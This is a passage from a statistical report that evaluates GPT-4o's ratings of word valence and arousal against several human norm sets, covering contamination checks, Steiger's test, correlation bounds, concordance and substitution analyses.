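Using the Warriner ratings to choose the prompt probably had only a small effect, since changing the prompt in the concreteness study moved the correlations by less than .04. That choice could explain GPT-4o's strong agreement with NRC only indirectly. The Warriner and NRC descriptions of arousal share much of their wording, so a prompt that suits one may suit the other.

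### Contamination

All three sets were online before OpenAI trained GPT-4o. If the model had learned the NRC scores better than the others, that would produce this pattern. It clearly doesn't reproduce the NRC scores from memory, since its correlation with them would then be close to 1, but partial learning would be harder to detect.

An older method gives some reason to doubt this explanation. The same tables include arousal estimates that Recchia and Louwerse published in 2015, based on words' similarity to ANEW words. These estimates correlate at .62 with Warriner, .51 with Glasgow and .68 with NRC, which implies correlations of .71, .73 and .88 with the common factor (this report's calculation). The NRC value again stands out, yet the estimates can't have drawn on the NRC scores, which didn't exist until 2018. So a method can agree unusually well with NRC without using its scores.

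Martínez and colleagues also collected new human ratings of valence and arousal, using 96 multi-word expressions for each. A program picked 12 expressions at random from each of eight bands of GPT-4o's ratings, using only expressions likely to be familiar. Sixteen people rated valence and 23 rated arousal. Their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at .95 for valence and .92 for arousal. With 96 items, the 95% confidence intervals are about .93 to .97 for valence and .88 to .95 for arousal (this report's calculation).

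These correlations are much higher than .74, mostly because of how the program chose the expressions. It took as many from the extremes as from the middle, where most expressions fall, and extreme items are easy to rank. If this doubled the standard deviation of GPT-4o's arousal ratings compared with an ordinary list, and the errors are equally large throughout, .92 would correspond to about .76 on that list (this report's calculation, with the doubling assumed for illustration). That is close to the .74 for the Warriner words, so there is no sign that GPT-4o does worse on items without published ratings.

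The check is not conclusive, because a model that had learned the score for *terrorist* could use it to estimate the score for *terrorist attack*. The new raters also received instructions based on GPT-4o's prompts, so they answered the same question as the model, unlike the raters behind the three older sets. The new ratings are therefore a fair test of whether GPT-4o can answer that question, but they don't show whether it is the right question to ask about arousal.

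### Testing whether one correlation is higher than another

GPT-4o's arousal ratings correlate at .81 with NRC and .74 with Warriner. Both correlations use the same GPT-4o ratings and nearly the same words, so a different sample of words that raised one would probably raise the other too. A test of the difference needs to account for this dependence, which the usual test for two independent correlations ignores.

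Steiger's test corrects for it. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two correlations, $r_3$ the correlation between the two human sets, $\bar r$ the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $n$ the number of words. The test first converts each correlation to $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, whose standard error hardly depends on the size of the correlation. It then calculates

$$Z=(z_1-z_2)\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2-2s}}$$

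$$s=\frac{r_3(1-2\bar r^2)-\tfrac12\bar r^2(1-2\bar r^2-r_3^2)}{(1-\bar r^2)^2}$$

The quantity $s$ estimates how strongly the two correlations vary together from sample to sample. Here $r_3$ is .68, $\bar r$ is .775 and $s$ is .39. The converted correlations are 1.127 and .950. With 13,864 words, $Z$ is about 18.8, above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test for independent correlations would have given 14.7 (this report's calculations).

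The difference is clearly significant with either value, but with so many words, almost any difference would be. Neither value shows what caused it. As the noise correction showed, GPT-4o can correlate more highly with NRC and still be closer to what Warriner's raters meant by arousal.

The test is more useful for checking whether a model predicts a human set as well as another human set does. Glasgow arousal correlates at .61 with the Warriner ratings and .56 with GPT-4o. With 4,083 words, and assuming that GPT-4o and Warriner correlate at .74 on them, $Z$ is about 5.7, so chance doesn't explain this difference either. It is less certain that GPT-4o predicts the same ratings better than NRC does, at .56 to .54. Because of rounding, the real difference could be between .01 and .03, and $Z$ between 1.3 and 3.8. Settling this requires the word-level data rather than the published table.

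With the word-level data, a bootstrap is easier and more flexible:

1. Keep only the words that have a score in all three human sets and from the model.
2. Draw a random sample of the same size from these words, with replacement, so that some words appear twice and others not at all. Each word keeps all four of its scores.
3. Calculate all the correlations, and the differences of interest, on this sample.
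4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each difference is its confidence interval.

Because the four scores stay together, the bootstrap automatically accounts for the overlap between correlations. It also works for Spearman correlations and for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the implied correlation of 1.04. It doesn't require the scores to follow a normal distribution, which helps because arousal ratings are skewed towards calm.

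*Extended data for 'Ratings of the emotional valence and arousal of collocations'* gives R commands for correlating two columns with missing values and for calculating a bootstrap interval with 20,000 samples. Its setting, "pairwise.complete.obs", works for two columns, but on a table of four it would calculate each correlation on different words, which we need to avoid in the first step.

A bootstrap over words also treats the human averages as fixed, so it estimates how much the results would change with other words but not with other raters. Resampling the raters too would require the individual ratings. Related words such as *murder* and *murderer* aren't fully independent, so the intervals will be somewhat too narrow.

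### Two values for the same human correlation

The correlations between Warriner and NRC in this study are higher than the .814 and .615 that Mohammad reported. None of the papers explains the difference, but we can rule out some possible reasons.

The choice of coefficient doesn't explain why Mohammad's correlations are lower than the later study's. Mohammad used Pearson correlations, and even the later study's Spearman correlations, .84 and .66, are higher. The 51 words missing from the later comparison don't explain the difference either. To lower the arousal correlation from .68 to .615, a typical missing word would have to lie about 3.3 standard deviations above the average in one set and 3.3 below it in the other (this report's calculation).

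Simple misalignment, with some words matched to the wrong rows, doesn't explain Mohammad's lower correlations well. It would lower the valence and arousal correlations by about the same percentage, but valence is about 5% lower and arousal about 10% lower.

The Warriner file used in the later study seems fine. Scott and colleagues found correlations of .93 for valence and .62 for arousal between the Glasgow and Warriner sets, almost the same as the .92 and .61 that Martínez and colleagues report. This suggests the problem lies in the NRC scores or in Mohammad's comparison.

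Some evidence suggests that the NRC file changed. The 2018 paper describes 20,007 terms, but Mohammad later listed the 2018 lexicon as version 1.1, with 19,971 terms. Losing 36 terms wouldn't matter, but the new version might also contain revised scores. The enlarged version 2, which mixes formats, can't be the cause, because it appeared in March 2025, after Martínez and colleagues had reported the same correlations in an August 2024 preprint.

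The reason remains unknown. Until someone recalculates the figures, it is safest to take all the correlations in a comparison from the same study. Using Mohammad's .615 in the common-factor calculation, for example, would raise the impossible 1.04 to 1.10, but it would mix correlations that may describe two different versions of the NRC scores.

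## Why one human benchmark cannot settle the question

A model that correlates well with one set of human ratings won't necessarily correlate about as well with another. Martínez and colleagues found that GPT-4o's arousal ratings correlate at .74 with the Warriner norms. The Warriner and NRC norms correlate with each other at .68, but even given both figures, GPT-4o's correlation with NRC could be almost anything from 0 to 1.

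### How far one correlation limits another

Let $M$ be the model's ratings, $A$ the human set we have and $B$ a set we don't have, all rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model correlates with $A$ at $r$, and $A$ correlates with $B$ at $p$. We can split $M$ and $B$ into a part that $A$ predicts and a leftover:

$$M = rA+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,u, \qquad B = pA+\sqrt{1-p^2}\,v$$

The leftovers $u$ and $v$ also have a standard deviation of 1, and neither correlates with $A$. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging over all words gives the correlation we want:

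$$r_{MB}=rp+\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-p^2)}\;r_{uv}$$

The unknown here is $r_{uv}$, the correlation between the leftovers. It can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so

$$r_{MB}\ \text{lies between}\ \ rp-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-p^2)}\ \ \text{and}\ \ rp+\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-p^2)}$$

For arousal and the NRC set, $rp$ is .74 × .68 = .50 and the square root is .49, so the range runs from .01 to nearly 1. For valence, where the two correlations are .90 and .86, it runs from .55 to nearly 1. The table uses GPT-4o's correlation with Warriner in each case. The three middle columns are this report's own calculations.

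| | Lowest possible | If the leftovers are unrelated | Highest possible | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, NRC | .01 | .50 | >.99 | .81 |
| Arousal, Glasgow | −.08 | .45 | .98 | .56 |
| Valence, NRC | .55 | .77 | >.99 | .87 |
| Valence, Glasgow | .66 | .83 | >.99 | .93 |

*When is correlation transitive?*, an online essay, proves this bound and shows that both ends are attainable. To reach the low end of .01, GPT-4o would have to be a very odd rater, departing from Warriner in exactly the opposite direction from NRC on every word. The essay also shows that if we know only $r$ and $p$, the correlation to expect is their product. All four actual values are higher than that, which is some evidence that the model and the human sets share a common factor. Noise in the Warriner averages would be enough to produce this pattern, because it leaves part of the true score in the residuals of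 both the model and the other human set.

Even a better model, one that correlates at .95 with Warriner arousal, could correlate at only .42 with NRC arousal. Checking a second human set may not help much. Knowing GPT-4o's arousal correlation with Glasgow as well as Warriner raises its lowest possible correlation with NRC only from .01 to .05. For valence, the minimum rises from .55 to .70, because the human sets agree better. These minimums are this report's own calculations.

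The bound is exact only if all the correlations are calculated on the same words. SAS's *When is a correlation matrix not a correlation matrix?* (2012) warns that correlations calculated pair by pair may be inconsistent with one another. In its example, an analyst guesses that two currencies will correlate at .6 with each other and at .9 with a third. That is impossible, because the formula gives a minimum of .62 when the other two correlations are both .9. For Warriner and NRC, the word lists differ by only 50 words, which hardly matters. The bounds in the Glasgow rows are more approximate, because that set shares far fewer words with the others.

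The bound also applies to other measures that researchers correlate with the norms, such as reading times. *Understanding the Impact of Convergent Validity on Research Results* (2010) argues that alternative measures of a construct rarely agree perfectly and that even small disagreements matter. A study's results may therefore depend on which set of arousal norms it uses.

### Two models that change places

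Plisiecki and Sobieszek (2023), in *Extrapolation of affective norms using transformer-based neural networks*, fine-tuned a language model to predict Warriner's ratings. Martínez and colleagues compared its estimates with GPT-4o's. They describe the model as GPT-3, but the English version is built on ERNIE 2.0. The table also shows how well the Warriner ratings predict the other two sets.

| | Fine-tuned model | GPT-4o | Warriner ratings |
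|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, with Warriner | .92 | .74 | – |
| Arousal, with NRC | .69 | .81 | .68 |
| Arousal, with Glasgow | .60 | .56 | .61 |
| Valence, with Warriner | .97 | .90 | – |
| Valence, with NRC | .86 | .87 | .86 |
| Valence, with Glasgow | .91 | .93 | .92 |

On arousal, the fine-tuned model wins easily on Warriner, loses clearly on NRC and wins narrowly on Glasgow. On valence, it wins on Warriner and loses narrowly on the other two. A researcher with only one set of human norms would have picked a winner without knowing that another set would reverse the result.

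The .92 isn't a fair score, however, because the model had trained on more than four-fifths of the words in the later comparison. Plisiecki and Sobieszek set aside 983 ANEW words for testing and split the other 12,885 Warriner words nine to one between training and validation. On the 983 test words, the model reached .76 for arousal and .95 for valence. Because the Warriner arousal ratings are noisy, even a perfect rater should reach only about .83, or .90 on the less likely reading of their reliability. A model can exceed that limit only by learning the noise too, which this one evidently did to reach .92.

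In the other rows, the fine-tuned model agrees with other groups' ratings about as well as the Warriner ratings do. It has learned to reproduce the Warriner group's answers to one question.

One reversal holds despite this objection. Plisiecki and Sobieszek didn't train their model on the Glasgow or NRC ratings, yet it beats GPT-4o on Glasgow arousal and loses to it on NRC arousal. The Glasgow difference is small (.60 to .56) but probably not due to chance. This report calculates a $Z$ of about 4.7 on Steiger's test, assuming that the two models correlate at .76 on these words, as they do on the full list.

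The fine-tuned model's valence result on Warriner is less certain than it looks. Its Spearman correlation is .87, which is .10 below its Pearson correlation and just below GPT-4o's Spearman of .88. The two measures rarely differ that much on ratings like these, so one of the model's two published numbers may be a misprint.

### Where disagreement between human sets comes from

If the human sets agreed almost perfectly, a model's results on them would have to be similar too. When they don't agree, knowing why helps determine whether to collect more data or stop treating the sets as interchangeable.

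| Possible source | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Noise | Agreement rises as more people rate each word, and the corrected correlation comes close to 1 |
| Population | Different groups disagree even with the same instructions and format |
| Instructions | Similar raters disagree when researchers randomly give them different instructions |
| Response format | Similar raters with the same instructions still disagree when one group uses a scale and the other makes best-worst choices |
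| Word sample | The same raters' correlation changes when researchers recalculate it on other words |
| More than one construct | The sets relate differently to outside measures, or two factors fit them better than one |

The last row overlaps with the others. Unclear or different instructions, for example, are one way for raters to end up judging different constructs.

Noise explains only part of the disagreement between the Warriner and NRC arousal ratings. Noise can be much greater for passages than for single words. In *LitArc-Bench* (2026), readers' average ratings of successive segments of a text had a median reliability of .531 for valence and .262 for arousal. With a reliability of .262, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach is about .51, or somewhat higher if readers differed mainly in the overall level of their ratings (this report's calculation). A low correlation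 with such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence against a model.

Differences between rater populations don't always affect correlations. In *The Affective Norms for Polish Short Texts (ANPST) Database Properties*, Imbir (2017) found that female psychology students gave more polarized valence ratings to 718 Polish sentences. More extreme ratings can leave the order of the items unchanged, but a difference that affects only some words changes it. For instance, Martínez and colleagues point out that men rated sexual words as more pleasant than women did in the Warriner data. The Glasgow raters were 72% women and the Warriner raters about 60%, so the two sets may disagree on such words. Comparing men's and women's averages separately would show whether this matters.

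The descriptions given to raters are broad enough to be interpreted in several ways. *Ousiometrics* (2021) notes that the NRC instructions used six or seven words or phrases for each end of a scale, which blurs what the ends mean. It also notes that these descriptions vary between studies, even those by the same researchers. The descriptions can also mix constructs. The Warriner instructions, reproduced in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), list "bored" at the unhappy end of the valence scale, although boredom is also a state of low arousal.

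A model's correlation with human ratings can change with the choice of words, even when the model and the raters stay the same. GPT-4o's concreteness ratings of multi-word expressions correlate at .81 with human ratings overall, but at only .56 for 486 common idioms such as *sit on the fence*. Martínez and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the idioms' narrow range of concreteness, since most of them are abstract. Sets of human norms that cover different words could seem to disagree for the same reason, so a model's correlations with them are comparable only on the words they share.

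### One name for two constructs

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they have the same name. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* describes two standard tests of "reading comprehension" that correlated at only .21 in one study of fairly skilled readers and .15 in another. Among the word norms, dominance is the clearest example of this fallacy, as the comparison of Warriner and NRC showed.

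Hollis and Westbury tested how well arousal scores predict the speed at which people recognize words. They split words into those recognized quickly and those recognized slowly, then grouped each set by meaning. Among the quick words, best-worst scores tended to predict recognition times better for concrete words, and rating-scale scores for abstract ones. The pattern reversed among the slow words. Hollis and Westbury suggest that the arousal of people and feelings may differ from the arousal of objects, and that the two formats capture these kinds to different degrees. They stress that this analysis was exploratory.

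Plisiecki and Sobieszek trained a version of their model only on concrete words and tested it on 364 abstract ones. Compared with a version trained and tested on a random mix, its correlation fell from .76 to .67 for arousal and from .86 to .71 for age of acquisition, while valence stayed at .94. Abstract words may simply be harder to predict. Arousal could also mean something slightly different for abstract words, but the larger drop for age of acquisition shows that a drop like this doesn't require a difference in meaning.

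A more direct approach is to check whether two sets of norms with the same name relate differently to outside measures. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, recommends predicting these differences in advance and deciding how large one must be to matter. Otherwise, a trivial difference can look important in a large sample. With 4,000 cases and two measures that correlate at .80, the difference between outside correlations of .10 and .12 is statistically significant. The difference for arousal is far larger, since it correlates negatively with valence in the Warriner set and positively in the Glasgow set.

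Another option is to test whether two factors fit the data better than one. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* did this for older and newer tests of attention control. Two correlated factors fit better, both when people first took the tests and when they retook them, so the two kinds of test seem to overlap without measuring quite the same thing. Three sets of arousal norms are too few for such a comparison, but ANEW, Warriner, Glasgow, NRC, and Hollis and Westbury's own norms share roughly 950 words, and five sets would be enough to test whether a single factor fits.

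These analyses cannot fully separate the effects of instructions and format, because the existing sets usually differ in both. An experiment could separate these effects, which matter for every comparison of arousal norms. Researchers could take 500 words, write two sets of instructions for arousal, and randomly assign people from one population to one set of instructions and one format (rating scale or best-worst), making four groups. Each scale group would need about 81 ratings per word for a reliability of .9, and each best-worst group about 48 judgments per word, as in the NRC set. At the speeds reported earlier, the experiment would take about 64 hours of rating and cost under $800 at the $12 an hour that Hollis and Westbury aimed to pay (this report's estimate, without platform fees or discarded work).

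### Trusting the most reliable set

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers have to decide what to do with norm sets that disagree. They could use the most reliable set. For arousal that would be NRC, which has a published reliability of .905, compared with .689 for Warriner. GPT-4o's score would then be a respectable .81.

Reliability measures how consistent a procedure's results are, and a procedure can be consistent while measuring the wrong thing. A word's letter count, for example, is perfectly reliable but useless as a measure of arousal. The two dominance sets are both fairly reliable but agree poorly with each other, and we can't tell from their reliabilities which set's raters were asked the right question.

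This option is reasonable when the sets differ mainly in noise, for instance when two panels of different sizes followed the same instructions. It also works when the researcher wants to predict answers to the particular question that raters answered for the more reliable set.

### Averaging the sets

Averaging reduces noise and the influence of any one set's peculiarities. The scores need rescaling first, because the sets use different units. For three rescaled sets, the model's correlation with their average is

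$$r_{\text{avg}}=\frac{r_1+r_2+r_3}{\sqrt{3+2(p_{12}+p_{13}+p_{23})}}$$

where the $r$ values are the model's correlations with the sets and the $p$ values are the sets' correlations with one another. GPT-4o would reach .93 for valence and .82 for arousal (this report's calculation, which treats all the correlations as if they covered the same words). The arousal result is higher than its correlation with any single set, and gives no hint that one of those correlations is .56.

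Averaging sets of human norms only makes sense if they measure the same construct. If one group rates *earthquake* low on dominance and another rates it high, the average matches neither group's judgment and falls near the middle, alongside words that both groups find neutral.

An average across norm sets can also favor a model that was trained on one of them. The fine-tuned model beats GPT-4o on the three-set arousal average, .86 to .82, but loses .74 to .78 without Warriner, the set it was trained on (again this report's calculation). Averaging is reasonable for valence, where one common factor fits the sets well, as long as none of the sets was used to train or tune the model.

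### Using human agreement as the pass mark

Conde and colleagues point out that a low correlation with human ratings counts less against a model when different sets of human ratings also disagree. It seems fair to require a model to agree with people only as well as people agree with one another, but that standard is easiest to meet where the human ratings are least reliable.

*Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* (2020) uses a lenient version of this test. It counts it as an indicator of "superhuman reliability" if its machine-made scores agree with either of two human sets better than the sets agree with each other. For English valence, the machine scores failed because the human sets correlated at .953 with each other and the machine scores correlated at most .941 with either. For arousal, the machine scores passed because the human sets correlated at .760 and the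 machine scores correlated at .761 with one set and .711 with the other.

A model could pass on dominance just by returning its valence ratings, so a pass can be weak evidence that it rates dominance as humans do. GPT-4o's valence ratings correlate at .87 with NRC valence, which correlates at about .46 with NRC dominance. If GPT-4o's valence ratings are related to NRC dominance only through NRC valence, their correlation with NRC dominance should be about .40, the product of the two correlations (this report's estimate). That is higher than the .326 correlation between the two human dominance sets.

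The test is more useful under two conditions. First, the human sets should agree well with each other. Conde and colleagues say that a correlation of about .8 or .9 generally counts as reliable. Second, the model should match the human correlation for every set, since matching it for only one is too easy. Under these conditions, the test works for valence, where the three human correlations range from .86 to .92. For arousal they range from .54 to .68, so no conclusion should rest on the test.

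### Reporting each set separately

Listing every correlation gives readers all the results. It would have shown the reversal between GPT-4o and the fine-tuned model immediately, and it lets readers with different purposes draw different conclusions. However, if the correlations rank the models differently, the list doesn't settle which one to use in a study. People can also quote whichever number they like best.

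Naming the main set before looking at the results solves most of this problem. Someone studying how words make readers feel could choose Warriner as the main test, because its raters reported their own feelings, and report Glasgow and NRC beside it. A poor result on NRC would then be a reason for caution about generalizing the findings, and a good one couldn't make up for failure on the main test. For arousal and dominance, this is the most defensible of the four options. For valence, it takes little more work than averaging and would show if a future model broke the pattern.

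## Checks that correlation with human averages leaves out

GPT-4o's valence ratings correlate at about .9 with each of the three human sets, but their distribution looks quite different. Martínez and colleagues found that the model's arousal ratings were more spread out than Warriner's and closer to the calm end. Correlation doesn't measure such differences, so adding more human sets doesn't help if the researcher only correlates with them.

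### Do the numbers match?

Part of the difference arises because GPT-4o is a single rater being compared with an average. A word's human average is 1.0 only if everyone chooses 1, which hardly ever happens, but GPT-4o's rating is close to 1 whenever it assigns nearly all its probability to 1. Martínez and colleagues had people rate 96 expressions for valence on a seven-point scale. Few averaged below 2 or above 6, although GPT-4o had rated many of the 96 as extreme.

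Siew, Chang and Wong (2025) report enough detail in *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor* to measure the mismatch. Students in Singapore rated 283 words and phrases of Singapore English, such as *suay* (unlucky), with 62 to 90 raters per property. GPT-4o then rated the same items, with prompts adapted from Martínez's. The last column below was calculated for this report.

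| | Mean, people | Mean, GPT-4o | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, GPT-4o | Correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (1–9) | 4.94 | 5.30 | 1.04 | 1.55 | .78 | .70 |
| Arousal (1–9) | 5.42 | 4.36 | .68 | 1.45 | .59 | .32 |
| Concreteness (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.40 | .73 | 1.09 | .69 | .58 |
| Humor (1–5) | 3.00 | 2.93 | .42 | .40 | .39 | .38 |

Lin's concordance coefficient lowers the correlation $r$ when the two lists differ in mean or standard deviation ($s$):

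$$r_c=\frac{2\,r\,s_x s_y}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

Concordance reaches 1 only if the model's ratings equal the human ratings. Model C from the first section, which halved the human ratings and added three, has a perfect correlation with them but a concordance of only .80.

The mismatch in arousal ratings would matter a great deal to anyone using a cut-off. If both distributions are roughly normal, about 73% of the items score above the neutral 5 in the human ratings and about 33% in GPT-4o's (this report's calculation). Siew and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the two sets of ratings in the share of items below any given point on the scale. That difference was .47 for arousal and .29 for valence, and it was significant for all four properties.

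A researcher should also plot the scores, because two sets of ratings can have similar means and standard deviations but different distributions. GPT-4o's humor ratings nearly match people's on both measures, but they cluster around 3, and their order matches the human order poorly.

Researchers who need human-like values can convert the model's ratings with a regression fitted on items that have both human and model ratings. For arousal in this study, the conversion would be 5.42 + .28 × (GPT-4o's rating − 4.36), so an 8 from GPT-4o becomes 6.4 (this report's calculation). This gives the best linear estimate for each item, but the converted scores vary less than human ratings, with a standard deviation of .40 instead of .68. Rescaling them to match the human standard deviation corrects this but makes the errors on individual items larger.

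Using ranks, as Martínez and colleagues suggest, also removes the mismatch. But GPT-4o's scores cluster around whole numbers, so words scored 3.98 and 4.02 may end up far apart in a ranking of 126,397 words. To test whether such small differences are meaningful, a researcher could check whether the model's order still correlates with the human order within a single cluster.

Checking the level and spread of a model's ratings requires human norms collected with rating scales, because best-worst scores are only relative. It also makes sense to compare the human norms with one another first, since two groups of people may use the same nine-point scale differently.

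### The severe end of a scale

A model can match people on most of a scale but differ from them at one end. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found this with hate speech. It used social media comments that people had rated by answering ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for killing a large group. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same questions about 5,990 comments.

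The analysis used a Rasch model, which places comments, questions and raters on a single scale:

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that a rater picks answer $k$, and $p_{k-1}$ the probability of the next milder answer. The hatefulness of the comment is $\theta$, and $\delta$ is how hateful a comment must be before raters agree with the question. The rater's own threshold is $\alpha$, and $\tau_k$ is the extra step needed to reach answer $k$.

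On 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, all nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. The thresholds also differed between models. GPT-5.4's was −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B's was −1.27, so for the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the harsher of two neighboring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's (this report's calculation, $e^{1.09}$). This difference would hardly affect a correlation, because the shift applies to every comment.

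Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted the scale to the models' answers alone. The resulting scores ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a Spearman correlation of .916). The milder questions, about respect, insults and attacks, were also spaced much as they are for people. But the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much higher on the scale than they are for people, so a comment had to score much higher before the models agreed with them. Humans and models agreed that one comment about violence against disabled people was violent, but 75% of human raters said it called for mass killing, compared with one of the nine models (11%).

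The researchers suggest that models interpret the severe questions more literally. But when asked the general question of whether a comment is hate speech, the models answered yes more often than their overall thresholds predicted. Describing the models as either too strict or too lenient would therefore be wrong for some questions.

High agreement among the models also hid a problem with the answer scales. "Strongly agree" should require more than "agree", so each $\tau_k$ should be larger than the one before. For the three most severe questions, these values were out of order, even though the models agreed well with one another about violence (.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human raters had also used the five answers to those questions inconsistently, so the answers had already been reduced to two in the collection.

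These results concern comments, but word norms allow a simpler version of the same check. A researcher can sort words into bands by human rating and compare the model's average with the human average in each band. The bands and the human averages should come from two different sets on the same scale, such as Warriner and Glasgow. With a single set, the top band would contain many words that scored high partly by luck, and the model's ratings for them would seem too low.

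### Errors that follow a pattern

A high correlation can hide a few large errors of one kind if most items are easy. Before the small-crowds study, *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) compared GPT-4 with people on six sets of norms. One set contains human judgments of how similar the two verbs are in each of 3,500 pairs, and GPT-4's ratings correlated with these judgments at .81.

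GPT-4 did much worse on antonyms, rating them as more similar than people did by 2.53 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.64. If the differences are roughly normal, GPT-4 overrated about 94% of the antonym pairs (this report's calculation). It made the same mistake with pairs such as *win* and *defeat* or *reap* and *sow*, probably because opposites appear in similar sentences. Earlier models that learned meaning from text also had trouble with opposites.

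Trott had GPT-4 judge how related an ambiguous word's meanings are in two phrases, and its ratings correlated with the human averages at .82. But the 20 pairs with the largest errors all used the word with different meanings, as in "red cape" and "rocky cape", and GPT-4 overrated the relatedness of every one. These errors would affect a researcher who used GPT-4's ratings to choose unrelated meanings for an experiment.

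For metaphors, the models' bias runs in the other direction. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 687 Italian and English metaphors from three GPT models, using the human raters' instructions. The models rated well-known metaphors lower than people did, as if they distinguished figurative from literal language more sharply. For familiarity and imageability (how easily a phrase calls up a picture), the errors grew as the human rating rose. They grew much less for comprehensibility.

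The researchers also conclude, on thinner evidence, that models do worse when a metaphor depends on bodily experience. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings correlated with people's at .77 for 62 metaphors about mental qualities and .60 for 62 about physical ones, a difference that chance could explain ($Z \approx 1.8$, calculated for this report). Two similar comparisons gave smaller differences in the same direction.

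Trott describes the error analyses as exploratory, and anyone who splits the items in enough ways will find some group that the model seems to rate poorly. Several independent human sets make such a finding easier to check. If a model overrates the same group of words compared with three sets, the problem is probably in the model, but an error that appears with only one set may come from that set's raters or instructions.

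### Relations between properties

The Glasgow raters judged nine properties, which form 36 pairs. Trott calculated the correlation for each pair from the human ratings of 871 word senses, and again from GPT-4's ratings. The two lists of 36 correlations correlated at .65, so GPT-4 reproduced much of the human structure, with some clear exceptions. Valence and arousal correlated at .31 for people and −.16 for GPT-4. The size of the thing a word refers to was almost uncorrelated with dominance for people (.09) but moderately correlated with it for GPT-4 (.38).

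As suggested earlier, the Glasgow raters may have understood arousal as pleasant excitement. GPT-4 received nearly the same instructions but still tended to rate unpleasant things as more arousing. The instructions alone may therefore not explain the Glasgow pattern, or GPT-4 may have understood them differently from young people in Scotland. GPT-4's correlation with Glasgow arousal was .66, slightly higher than the .57 for GPT-4o under a different prompt, but the items and models also differed.

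### Replacing human ratings in a regression

Psychologists mostly use norms as inputs to further analyses, so one practical test is whether the machine ratings lead to the same result. Trott calls this substitution analysis. The researcher reruns a regression with the language model's ratings in place of the human ones and compares the coefficients and the fit. A change in a coefficient's sign would lead to a different conclusion, while a change in its size is usually less serious.

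The first test repeated an earlier analysis that had used properties of a word, including its frequency and the age at which people learn it, to predict human ratings of how much the word's form resembles its meaning. When Trott replaced the human ratings with GPT-4's, none of the eight coefficients examined changed sign, but three changed significantly in size. In a similar test on the relatedness of word meanings, four of five coefficients changed in size, and all the effects were weaker with GPT-4's ratings.

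To compare coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$, Trott divided their difference by the combined standard error (SE):

$$z=\frac{b_1-b_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2}}$$

The published formula has a minus sign under the root, evidently a misprint. The formula also treats the two regressions as independent, although they use the same items. If the two estimates tend to err in the same direction, as one would expect, the test will miss some real differences.

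Another test, by Trott, measured how well the distance between two uses of a word predicts people's judgments of how related the uses are. Trott calculated this distance separately from people's and GPT-4's ratings of how strongly the word in each context involves the senses and the body. The regression explained 71.9% of the variance in the relatedness judgments with human ratings and 71.8% with GPT-4's.

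That near-tie is less impressive than it looks, because the other predictors explain most of the variance. By this report's estimate from the published coefficients and standard errors, the regression would explain about 70% of the variance without either distance measure, and each measure, one based on GPT-4's ratings and the other on people's, adds about two percentage points. The human coefficient was larger in magnitude (−3.42 against −2.36), but relative to their standard errors the two are almost equal, at −7.1 and −6.9. The difference in size may therefore only reflect a difference in spread between the two distance measures.

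### Response times and brain responses

Predicting behavior is a harder test than predicting other ratings, because the match can't come from a shared rating scale. Mangiaterra and colleagues reran earlier studies of how people process Italian metaphors. In one, people decided as quickly as possible whether each of 64 metaphors made sense. Another measured the N400, a negative change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a stimulus. The N400 is usually weaker for familiar metaphors.

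The table shows how well familiarity ratings from different sources predicted these responses. AIC measures how well a regression fits, with a penalty for each extra parameter, and lower values are better. The N400 results come from electrodes over the middle and back of the head.

| Source of familiarity ratings | Response times, AIC | N400, coefficient | N400, t |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1329 | .95 | 3.72 |
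| GPT-4o | 1331 | .57 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1347 | .40 | 2.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | no significant effect | .55 | 2.84 |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted response times almost as well as human ratings did, with a slight AIC difference of 2. For GPT-4o-mini the difference was 18, which is large, even though its ratings were a highly significant predictor on their own. A significant coefficient therefore isn't enough to show that machine ratings can replace human ones. Contamination is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's success, because the human ratings for these metaphors weren't online before the models' stated training cutoff.

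The N400 results are more mixed. At the front of the head, human familiarity ratings predicted the response, but no model's did. Human imageability ratings predicted it at both sites, but no model's did. GPT-4o's imageability ratings for the Italian metaphors correlated with people's at .65, the same as its familiarity ratings, so the correlations didn't indicate that its familiarity ratings would work as a predictor and its imageability ratings wouldn't.

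The failure on imageability is weaker evidence than it seems. The effect of human ratings was itself small, with a t of 2.66 at the middle and back of the head. If GPT-4o's ratings predict the N400 only as far as they agree with people's, we should expect a t of about .65 × 2.66 = 1.7, which isn't significant (this report's estimate). The effect of human ratings also disappeared when the researchers added other ratings to the regression. A larger study could find that GPT-4o's imageability ratings predict the N400 too.

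For valence and arousal, the same test could use the word recognition times that Hollis and Westbury used. Running the regression once with each human set and once with the model's ratings would show whether the model's result falls within the range of the human results. Controlling for word frequency is worthwhile for the model's ratings, as it is for the human scores.

### What is peculiar to one model

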